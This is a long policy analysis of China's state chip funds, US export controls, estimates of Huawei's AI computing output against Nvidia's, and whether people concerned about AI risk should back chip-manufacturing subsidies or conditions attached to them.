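Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, and the United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in 2022. The funds can pay for factories, but they cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography scanners. About two-fifths of Huawei's output in 2026 also still depends on foreign memory.

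### Which came first, the funds or the controls?

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, buys shares in Chinese chip companies. It has raised money in three rounds.

| Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | First fund, about 139 billion yuan | |
| 2019 | Second fund, about 204 billion yuan | Restrictions on sales to Huawei |
| October 2022 | | First broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
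| October 2023 | | Tighter chip limits, two Chinese chip developers listed |
| May 2024 | Third fund, 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | |
| December 2024 | | Controls on HBM sales |
| January 2026 | | Case-by-case review of H200 sales |
| September 2026 | New five-year plan for electronics manufacturing | |
| November 2026 | | Controls on rented computing power and on sales to five more countries |

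China set up its first state chip fund eight years before the October 2022 export controls, so they can't be why China has such funds. According to DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund*, the aim was for China to make 40 percent of the chips it needs by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. Those targets cover all chips, most of which are far simpler than AI chips.

China set up its third chip fund 19 months after the export controls. The Star's *China sets up third fund with US$47.5bil to boost semiconductor sector* (2024) reports that the controls gave renewed urgency to China's drive for self-sufficiency. Fortune (2024) also lists the controls, along with recent successes by Chinese chipmakers, as possible motives for the fund.

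But China has launched a fund every five years, each larger than the last. The second was 1.47 times as large as the first. At the same growth rate, the third would have been about 300 billion yuan, and the actual fund was only 15 percent larger than that. By this crude test, the controls explain about 44 billion yuan (roughly $6 billion) of the third fund. However, two earlier funds are very weak evidence of a trend, and the second may have been partly a response to American measures against Huawei.

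The third fund has 19 shareholders, according to TechNode's *China's Big Fund registers new chip company with $47.5 billion capital* (2024). The Ministry of Finance holds 17.4 percent, or about 60 billion yuan, and an arm of the China Development Bank holds 10.5 percent, or about 36 billion. The fund's $47.5 billion will be spread over several years and many companies, while TSMC alone plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. Earlier Chinese efforts to build up chipmaking included notable failures and corruption scandals, according to Fortune.

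China has since brought in other investors. In June 2026, a group of companies set up a 3.91 billion yuan fund for long-term chip research (Cao, 2026, *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund*). A subsidiary of the memory maker CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) owns 30 percent of it, and an Alibaba subsidiary owns 10.2 percent (Anadolu Ajansı, *Çinli şirketler, çip sektöründe uzun vadeli yatırım için özel sermaye fonu kurdu*). In July, the insurer China Life planned to put almost 5 billion yuan into another chip fund (Li, 2026, *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy*). Together, these two amounts equal less than 3 percent of the Big Fund's third round.

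China's new five-year plan, which runs to 2030, makes "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" its top priority, according to People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026). Analysts quoted there say China is moving from piecemeal fixes to rebuilding the whole industry. This is consistent with China expecting to lose access to more foreign suppliers, but it wanted to make its own chips long before the plan.

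American policy has been less steady. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration stopped enforcing it in May 2025 and withdrew most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called that month's new controls economic coercion and promised to take "necessary measures".

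Congress may soon go further. On 3 December 2026 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed adding a group of chip-control bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Another, the MATCH Act, aims to align allies' rules on chipmaking equipment with American ones. None of the bills had become law by early December.

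### Where money helps and where it doesn't

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has received a lot of state money. In June 2026 the Big Fund, a state chip fund, became its third-largest shareholder after a record buyout (Cao 2026, *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). A buyout changes who owns a fab but does not necessarily add machines to it.

SMIC has no EUV scanners, so it makes fine patterns with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines by exposing the same layer several times, which slows production and raises costs. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese companies will have advanced lithography machines of their own before 2030, and expects TSMC to keep its twofold lead in transistor density until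 then.

SMIC does not publish its yields, so outsiders can only estimate them. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, a larger die is less likely to escape them:

yield of large die = (yield of small die)^(large area ÷ small area)

In an example from Epoch AI, if 70 percent of the 137 square millimetre dies for a Huawei phone chip work, only 12 percent of 800 square millimetre dies from the same line would work. By the same formula, the yield would be about 18 percent for the 665 square millimetre dies made for Huawei's 2025 AI chip, the Ascend 910C, and about 35 percent for the roughly 400 square millimetre dies made for its successor, the Ascend 950. The higher yield probably explains why Huawei made the dies smaller. It gets about twice as much working silicon from each wafer, but each chip contains 40 percent less silicon.

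Huawei did not need SMIC for many of its earlier chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei obtained about $500 million of 7 nanometre wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company, Sophgo. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from South Korea.

HBM is now the tightest limit. Before the December 2024 controls took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. After that, the companies will have to depend on CXMT, a smaller company called XMC, and smugglers.

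State support and strong demand are helping CXMT expand quickly. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. The 2028 rate equals 1.2 million wafers a year, about three times what SK hynix's Indiana plant might process. But CXMT's memory is about two generations behind the leaders', and a smaller share of its stacks works.

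Packaging is the step of chipmaking where China is strongest. Companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have decades of experience, and export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond one die directly onto another. Besi, a Dutch maker of such machines, made about 27 percent of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent by the fourth quarter. Huawei plans to use this kind of bonding to stack two layers of logic in its AI chips, which would partly make up for SMIC's older process. Huawei does not expect to sell such a chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to stack logic made on a much better process.

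Chinese toolmakers are making progress too. Naura introduced its own bonding machine in March 2026. State money therefore helps most in packaging, where companies can buy foreign machines or copy them within a few years, and least in lithography.

### How much computing power does China make?

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output by adding up the memory Huawei could get from each source and calculating how many chips it would support. The last column of the table gives those chips in H100-equivalents, counting a 910C as 0.76 of an H100 and a 950 as about half.

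| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1.5 million** | **870,000** |

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total at 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges most favorable to Huawei, Huawei's share is only 6 percent. The Wall Street Journal separately reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, which supports Epoch AI's total but not its breakdown. The smuggling figures are the least reliable because Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue.

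Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei makes about 80 percent of China's AI computing power. If so, all Chinese designers together will produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, just under 5 percent of Nvidia's output. Chinese companies may also rent about 1 million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. The forecast predates the November rule that restricts such rentals.

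Losing the stockpile will sharply limit Huawei's output. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, barely more than in 2026, while Nvidia would make close to 100 million. Huawei could make more chips by using slower memory, as it does in the 950PR, but those chips suit fewer tasks. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 in an optimistic case where Chinese memory makers use 18 times as many wafers for HBM as at the end of 2026.

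The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half as much as Nvidia. That does not fit Epoch AI's 2026 total of 880,000, because a hundred times that is almost four times what Nvidia makes this year. The claim would be about right for chips with Chinese HBM alone, because a hundred times 120,000 is 12 million, about half of Nvidia's output.

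Satellite images of data centres offer a partial check on such estimates. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest in China. They counted and measured the cooling units to estimate how much heat the campus can remove, and from that how much power its chips can use. They used estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time to judge which chips it contained.

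Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Horinger holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with a range of roughly 3 to 12 percent. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion.

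The comparison covers single sites, and China could spread its chips across more sites. Horinger is also poor evidence of what China can make alone, because more than 90 percent of its chips are 910Cs, many of which contain dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

Chinese AI companies are using Huawei's chips for more of their work. In December 2026 the AI lab DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Serving users is easier than training because a company can divide the work among many small groups of chips. DeepSeek had earlier tried to train a model on Ascend chips, but it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

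Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. If the claim is true, software is no longer a complete barrier to large training runs in China, though the supply of chips still limits how many companies can do them.

### Did the controls create a rival?

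Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese AI companies a reason to buy from Huawei and the state a reason to fund chip factories. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes Huawei as increasingly central to Chinese AI after Washington moved in November to cut off smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* suggests that the growing use of Chinese chips could eventually put China at the centre of global AI development.

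The effect on software is the most convincing part of this argument. Huawei's programming tools are years behind Nvidia's, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. When they can't, they use Huawei's chips and report bugs in its tools, which Huawei can fix without new chipmaking machines. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei more of these users.

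Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing would have built its chip industry anyway. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), Chan told a House committee that China is pursuing a "full-stack" approach to AI, from chips to applications. A country with that aim would want its own chips even if Nvidia's were freely available. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026), Somala and Bye add that controls restrict the main ways Huawei could expand.

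Both sides can be right, because controls on chips and controls on equipment have opposite effects on Chinese chipmakers. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives them customers, while a ban on scanners and other tools limits how many they can serve. In 2026 the limit on supply matters more. CXMT and XMC cannot make enough HBM for the Chinese chip designers that already want it, so extra customers mainly raise prices and profits, which could pay for more factories over several years.

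The dispute therefore depends on how much the controls speed up China's own production. Suppose China makes 1.1 million H100-equivalents this year and could import another 3 million if there were no controls. Without controls, imports and domestic output both grow by a factor of 1.5 each year. With them, China has only its own output, but that output doubles each year. The controls stop reducing China's annual supply after:

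years = log(4.1 ÷ 1.1) ÷ log(2 ÷ 1.5) = 4.6

If the controls raised the growth factor only from 1.5 to 1.6, China would take about 20 years to catch up with the supply it would have had without them. If restrictions on equipment cancelled out all the extra growth, it would never catch up.

These growth rates are invented, but they illustrate why people's view of the controls depends on when they expect decisive advances in AI. Someone who expects those advances in 2040 has more reason to worry that the controls will help Huawei in the 2030s than someone who expects them by 2030. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, because it might master EUV by then and would have fewer problems with electricity.

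So far the evidence differs by production step. If controls mainly stimulate Chinese industry, it should advance fastest where they are strictest. HBM fits that prediction, since CXMT is increasing its HBM wafers sixfold in 2026, after the United States restricted foreign sales to China. Lithography doesn't fit, because it has been under some of the strictest controls for years and China still has no EUV scanner in production. This suggests that controls encourage substitutes where Chinese companies can still buy or build most of the tools, and hold production back where they cannot.

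Beijing's decision to block most deliveries of Nvidia's H200 supports the view that it would have built a domestic chip industry even without export controls. A government that wanted Chinese chips only because it could not get American ones would have let its companies buy the H200. But Chinese officials may have learned from earlier controls that Washington can cut off supplies at any time, in which case the controls still influenced the decision.

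Huawei's output in 2027 will be better evidence, because its stockpile of foreign parts should be gone. If output keeps growing with Chinese memory, the controls on HBM delayed Huawei by only a year or two. If it falls, Huawei's recent growth came largely from foreign parts. Records from SMIC and CXMT would help even more, especially data on their yields and the share of their new tools that comes from Chinese suppliers. Planning documents from before October 2022 could show how large the third fund would have been without the controls, but Beijing is unlikely to publish them.

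### What would a second supply chain change?

American leverage over China depends mostly on how many chips China can make compared with how many it wants, but a verified agreement to limit AI depends on the absolute number, because even a small share of world output is enough for very large training runs.

| Chinese output per year (H100-equivalents) | Share of Nvidia's expected 2028 output | American leverage | A verified agreement |
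|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | Strong over China, and China has few chips to export | Already has to cover Chinese fabs |
| 15 million | 15% | Weaker over China, and some other countries have an alternative | Needs full records from Chinese fabs and memory plants |
| 50 million | 50% | Controls mostly send buyers to Chinese sellers | China is an equal partner in monitoring production |

The first row is roughly China's position in 2026, and would be Huawei's position in 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM. The second row is the optimistic case for 2030. None of the estimates above comes close to the third row this decade.

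If China makes 1 million AI chips a year, it will use nearly all of them itself, so countries such as Malaysia or Brazil couldn't buy many from Huawei if the United States threatened to stop selling to them. If China makes 15 million, about two-thirds of what Nvidia produces in 2026, it could sell a few million abroad. That would be enough for several countries with modest needs, and China might sell the chips without conditions on who uses them. American threats would then work mainly on countries that want the best chips or very large numbers of them.

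The United States and its allies would keep some leverage if Chinese fabs still needed foreign machines and spare parts. In the long run, the growth of Chinese toolmakers therefore matters as much as the number of chips Chinese fabs make, because a fab with only Chinese tools could keep running through any embargo.

Slowing Chinese production reduces the number of chips that inspectors have to track, but a verified agreement would need access to Chinese factories even at the lowest level of output, 1 million H100-equivalents a year. That is enough for ten clusters that could each do a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month, if their software and networks work as well as Nvidia's.

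Satellites could not replace them. The range for Horinger is 105,000 H100-equivalents wide, so even close observers of the site could miss enough computing power for a run of that size. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington also cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like a requirement that sellers identify their customers. Such a requirement would apply to chips that American companies sell or rent, but Beijing would have to supply the records for chips that Huawei makes and installs in China.

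A larger Chinese chip industry could make Beijing more willing to sign an agreement, because China could resume production if the United States withdrew. It would also make the agreement easier for China to break. As long as Huawei depends on foreign memory and tools, other countries can respond to a violation by cutting off those supplies, and Chinese output would fall within a year or so. Once the whole supply chain is in China, they could no longer respond this way and would have to rely on inspections to discover a violation early.

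## Should people worried about AI risk support or oppose chip subsidies?

Many groups that campaign on AI risk have detailed views on export controls and chip tracking, but few have said whether governments should subsidize chip factories. The groups that want to slow AI down rarely mention subsidies. The best-known endorsement of subsidies comes from authors who want the United States to stay competitive.

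### Who has taken a position

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends that countries build AI chip fabs on their own territory, with subsidies covering the extra cost. Under the same strategy, governments would also track chips to keep them from terrorists and small rogue states, and rival powers would deter each other from seizing sole control of superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts this.

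*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and deny chips to countries that refuse to join. O'Keefe mentions the CHIPS Act as an example of American investment in AI, but none of the plan's three commitments concerns subsidies. The plan depends on allies controlling the supply chain together, so a fab in Taiwan serves it as well as one in Arizona, as long as Taiwan is safe.

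The Institute for Progress (IFP) has written about how to spend the research part of the CHIPS money. In *How to Make the NSTC a Moonshot Success* (2024), it urged the NSTC, a new national research centre with up to $11 billion in funding, to take on ambitious shared projects. In comments to the federal government, IFP (2025) wanted the centre to help fix security weaknesses in AI chips and make the solutions widely available. IFP took no position on grants for fabs in those comments.

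*FLI Response to Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Request for Comments* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024) argued for building governance features into chips. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) does not appear to have published a position on chip subsidies.

PauseAI, which campaigns for a global halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, proposes sending inspectors into chip factories and considering limits on progress in lithography and chip design (PauseAI 2024). Its *Building the Pause Button* calls the supply chain's chokepoints "great news for governance". Neither document mentions subsidies, and neither does the published summary of *A Narrow Path*, the campaign group ControlAI's plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years.

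The most direct debate took place on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think*, a post from around late 2025, argued that where companies make chips will have little effect on who benefits from AI. Two specialists in chip policy disagreed in the comments, and the author partly conceded.

### Keeping chips in democratic hands

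Hendrycks and colleagues base their case for subsidies on the risk that China will invade Taiwan. They report that many analysts see a double-digit chance of this within a decade. They argue that an invasion would damage Western AI much more than Chinese AI, because China has been spending as much as one CHIPS Act every year on its own chip industry. An invasion could give China a decisive lead.

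People worried about AI risk could also support chip subsidies because subsidies might help governments enforce AI rules. A plan like O'Keefe's works only if the countries that regulate AI can cut off those that don't. If most fabs are in countries willing to regulate, anyone trying to escape the rules would need years to build another supply chain. A secure chip supply in the United States could also make a crisis over Taiwan less dangerous, since American leaders would have less reason to fight for TSMC's fabs or to rush unsafe AI into use before China caught up.

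A sudden Chinese lead is unlikely, though. Based on the figures in earlier sections, chipmakers will have sold the equivalent of at least 43 million H100s by the end of 2026. If 72 percent of those are in the United States and 10 percent in China, the United States leads by about 27 million. China makes roughly 1.1 million a year. Even if the rest of the world stopped making chips and China doubled its output every year, China would not close the gap until the second half of 2030. Other countries would have some time to build replacement fabs, but they would have to do it without much of TSMC's expertise.

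### More compute and a faster race

Chip manufacturing capacity is the tightest limit on the growth of compute, according to CNAS. Subsidies that add capacity therefore weaken one of the few limits on AI development. Someone who agrees with PauseAI that governments should consider slowing progress in hardware has a reason to oppose them. Barnett's advice to keep chipmaking equipment away from countries that would reject inspections is a weaker objection to subsidies, because it would still allow fabs in America.

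Subsidies could also give governments a reason to want a larger AI industry. A government that has spent billions on fabs, and owns a tenth of Intel, gains when AI companies buy more chips. O'Keefe warns that states may be lenient towards their national champions. Rival governments may see the spending as a bid for dominance and spend more themselves. The EA Forum author argues that if dangerous AI is close, the priority is global cooperation to prevent loss of control, which fights over hardware make harder.

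Subsidies probably have little direct effect on the speed of AI progress, because they relocate more chipmaking capacity than they add. In the invented example used earlier, a subsidised fab adds only 4,000 wafers a month to world output, or 2.3 percent of what TSMC's 3 nanometre lines made in June 2026. AI compute grows by 2.3 percent in about a week if it triples every year, and in about six weeks if growth slows to 20 percent a year. On these numbers, blocking the fab would delay AI by about six weeks at most. The stronger objection to subsidies is therefore their effect on governments' incentives.

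### Too late or too small to bother with

*Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think* argues for ignoring subsidies whether AI advances quickly or slowly. If AI advances very fast, the decisive period will be over before a new fab opens. If it advances slowly, chips will go wherever people can earn the most from them, and a ban will work like a tax because smugglers and foreign cloud companies will find ways around it. The countries that use AI most will then gain the most. For example, if Chinese companies are allowed to automate their factories with AI and American companies are not, China will get the growth even if the chips are American.

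One commenter who works on chip export policy replied that the years from now to 2035 fall between these two cases, and that chips have a large effect in that period. A country with ten times as much compute can run ten times as many AI agents, even if its rival's models are just as good. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, estimated that chip controls adopted in 2025 could affect Chinese models by 2027, and that controls on chipmaking equipment could do so by around 2030.

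The post's author accepted that export controls probably matter but was not convinced that production policy does. The author conceded that the post had missed one effect of where chips are made. Buyers cannot reliably check a finished chip for hidden backdoors, so they care who made it. This also affects international agreements, because China would have little reason to trust a monitoring feature in a chip made entirely in the United States.

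Campaigners' limited time strengthens the case for ignoring subsidies. By January 2025, the Commerce Department had awarded 19 companies $30.7 billion, plus $5.5 billion in loans, for 40 fab projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*. Groups concerned with AI risk are small and unlikely to raise or lower these sums much. They could instead use their meetings with lawmakers to push for the location checks in the Chip Security Act, which was moving through Congress in April, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

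### Two sets of assumptions

People's answers depend mostly on four estimates: when dangerous AI will arrive, how much of a subsidised fab's output is new, how likely the loss of Taiwan is, and whether a government with more leverage would use it for safety. A simple score shows how the estimates interact:

score = t × (10q − 10a + 20w)

Here t is the chance that the fab opens early enough to matter, q the chance that the government uses its extra leverage for safety, a the share of the fab's output that is new, and w the chance of losing Taiwan's factories after the fab opens. The weights are invented, and American production after the loss of Taiwan's factories counts for twice as much as a government's use of its leverage for safety. Campaigning for or against the subsidy takes 1 point of effort, so it makes sense to support the subsidy if the score is above 1, oppose it if the score is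 below −1, and otherwise do neither.

| | Late AI, more trust in government | Early AI, less trust in government |
|---|---|---|
| Fab opens in time (t) | 90% | 10% |
| Government uses leverage for safety (q) | 40% | 10% |
| Share of output that is new (a) | 20% | 60% |
| Loss of Taiwan (w) | 20% | 5% |
| **Score** | **5.4** | **−0.4** |
| **Recommendation** | **Support** | **Leave alone** |

Timing is the only one of the four estimates that changes either person's answer by itself. It determines whether the subsidy is worth acting on, while the other three determine whether to support or oppose it. If the person in the first column expected AI as early as the person in the second, their score would fall from 5.4 to 0.6, and the subsidy would no longer be worth campaigning for. Replacing any other single estimate with the one from the second column leaves that score at 1.8 or higher. The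 person in the second column would oppose the subsidy, with a score of −3.6, if they expected AI to come late.

Changing one of the weights can also reverse the answer. The weight of 20 treats it as good for America to keep making AI chips after losing access to Taiwan's chips. Someone who mainly wants AI to slow down could see the resulting shortage as the one benefit of a terrible event, and an American fab would reduce that shortage. Changing the weight to −20 lowers the first score from 5.4 to −1.8, which means opposing the subsidy. Hendrycks and colleagues could agree with a supporter of a pause on every forecast and still reach the opposite conclusion about the subsidy.

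The weight on new output may also be too high, because a subsidised fab might speed up AI by only a few weeks. If the weight were 2 instead of 10, the person in the second column would leave subsidies alone even if AI came late.

### Would a government use its leverage for safety?

Recent American decisions give reason for doubt. The administration used its power over chip exports to raise revenue from H200 sales to China. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) called this a "pay-to-play scheme".

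Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares the customer checks and laboratory tests in the January 2026 export rules with Plan A, a US-China deal proposed by the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. Under Plan A, chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and either country could eventually halt the chips remotely. The essay argues that the January rules go a substantial part of the way there, but officials adopted them as part of a plan to sell chips to China, for reasons that had little to do with AI safety. The government has therefore shown that it can impose such checks quickly.

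There is some evidence on the other side. Astral Codex Ten reports that in 2026 the government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable because it feared that people could use the model for hacking and terrorism, and allowed it back once the company promised more safeguards. But officials did this by pressuring the developer, which required no power over chip factories.

Governments may also change their minds as AI improves. In Plan A's scenario, the idea stays outside mainstream politics until 2028 or 2029. Someone who finds that plausible could support building up leverage now for a later government to use, but a government that wanted to race could also use that leverage.

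### What conditions came with past subsidies?

A government could make safety measures a condition of chip subsidies. The CHIPS Act shows that attaching conditions can be politically feasible. Its Section 103 restricts companies that take grants from materially expanding chip production in China for ten years, according to ChinaTalk. Members of Congress had feared that the grants would free up the companies' own money to expand there.

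Industry opposition defeated a broader bill to screen American investment abroad. But chipmakers restrained their criticism because they were about to receive $39 billion in subsidies. Companies that expect public money seem to resist new rules less. *China CHIPS Act Guardrails* (Ebrahimi, 2023) discusses whether "money for national-security compliance" could become as important a policy tool as export controls.

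| Condition | Applies to | Link to AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year limit on expansion in China | Factory grants | Indirect, may slow a rival's chip production |
| Possible repayment after sensitive joint research or licensing | Factory grants | Indirect, limits the spread of chip technology |
| Research-security plans | Research awards | Indirect, protects technology from theft |
| Domestic production requirements | Research awards | None |

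The repayment condition is broad. The Commerce Department can reclaim a grant if a company knowingly does joint research with, or licenses technology to, a "foreign entity of concern" and the technology raises national security concerns. In ChinaTalk's *Chips Avengers! CHIPS Act, AI, and Beijing's Revenge*, the analyst Reva Goujon points out that the Commerce Secretary can reinterpret the condition over time, which should make companies nervous. According to NIST, the department also proposed tighter limits for chips critical to national security, such as those for quantum computing and specialised military uses. The research-security plans appear in NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024).

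None of these conditions concerns AI safety. They don't require a company to count the AI chips it makes, report who buys them or add security features.

The government has also applied and enforced conditions unevenly. GlobalFoundries won up to $1.5 billion in 2024 without promising to limit share buybacks, and later announced $500 million in buybacks, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why the CHIPS Act fell short of its strategic promise*. In testimony to Congress, Ramzanali cited reports that the office running the programme had lost two-fifths of its staff. A reporting requirement for AI chips would achieve little if the office had too few people to review the reports.

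### How could a government add safety conditions?

Research awards are the easiest place to start adding security conditions. The Commerce Department expected to issue new awards as "other transaction agreements", according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Opens New Funding Opportunity for Semiconductor R&D* (2025). These agreements are free of the standard terms for federal grants and contracts, so officials have more freedom to negotiate. The seven companies that signed letters of intent in July 2026 did not yet have final awards, so the department could still ask for security work in return. But most of them don't make AI chips in volume, so such conditions would improve future technology without revealing where today's chips go.

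Factory grants cover much more production, but most are already signed, and the department needs the company's agreement to change one. It still has some bargaining power because it pays in stages. By July 2025 companies had met 24 of 161 milestones and received $6 billion, according to *The CHIPS Act Renegotiation*, a blog post by the company Granted AI. The administration has already reopened several agreements to ask for more investment, and it could ask for production records in the same way.

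Chipmakers can turn down a subsidy if meeting its conditions would cost them more than the subsidy is worth. TSMC's $6.6 billion grant equals 2.5 percent of the $265 billion it plans to invest in Arizona. The 35 percent tax credit is worth far more, but Congress would have to change the law to attach a safety condition to it. Tariff relief may be a better bargaining tool because the administration negotiates it directly.

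The administration has been moving toward fewer conditions on chip subsidies. After the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, the law firm Wilson Sonsini said in a summary, *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan*, that it expected the CHIPS office to streamline its funding requirements. A short condition that uses records chipmakers already keep would have a better chance of being adopted than a long list of requirements.

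TSMC and Amkor could report how many AI chips they make for each customer and agree to admit inspectors if an international agreement required it. But neither company decides what features Nvidia puts into its chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two such features, location checks and offline licensing. Under offline licensing, a chip needs a valid licence to keep working.

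Export rules, unlike factory grants, bind chip designers such as Nvidia. In 2025, a foreign company in most countries could receive up to 1,700 advanced chips without a licence, so a smuggler with 60 shell companies could have ordered 102,000. That year, IFP proposed a much lower limit for companies in suspected smuggling hubs, unless the chips had security features such as location checks. Chip designers would then have a commercial reason to add the features, at little cost to taxpayers.

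IFP also proposed zones where the government would speed up permits and help finance power plants for data centres of at least 5 gigawatts, in return for security strong enough to resist foreign states. Unlike conditions on a fab grant, this security condition would reach the companies that train and run AI.

Reporting conditions could take effect when a company signs its subsidy agreement, years before its new fab opens, and could cover chips it already makes elsewhere. They therefore avoid the timing problem that weakens the case for the subsidies themselves. If Congress is going to spend the money anyway, a campaign for a reporting condition only has to produce an expected benefit greater than the 1 point deducted for the campaign. If there is a 40 percent chance that the government uses the information for safety, the condition has to be worth more than 2.5 points when used. If the chance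 is 10 percent, it has to be worth more than 10 points, which is the earlier score for all the extra leverage from a new fab.

The reasonable course for most people worried about AI risk is to leave the size of the subsidies to others and ask for production records whenever the government negotiates an award. Those who think the government would ignore the records should spend their effort elsewhere.
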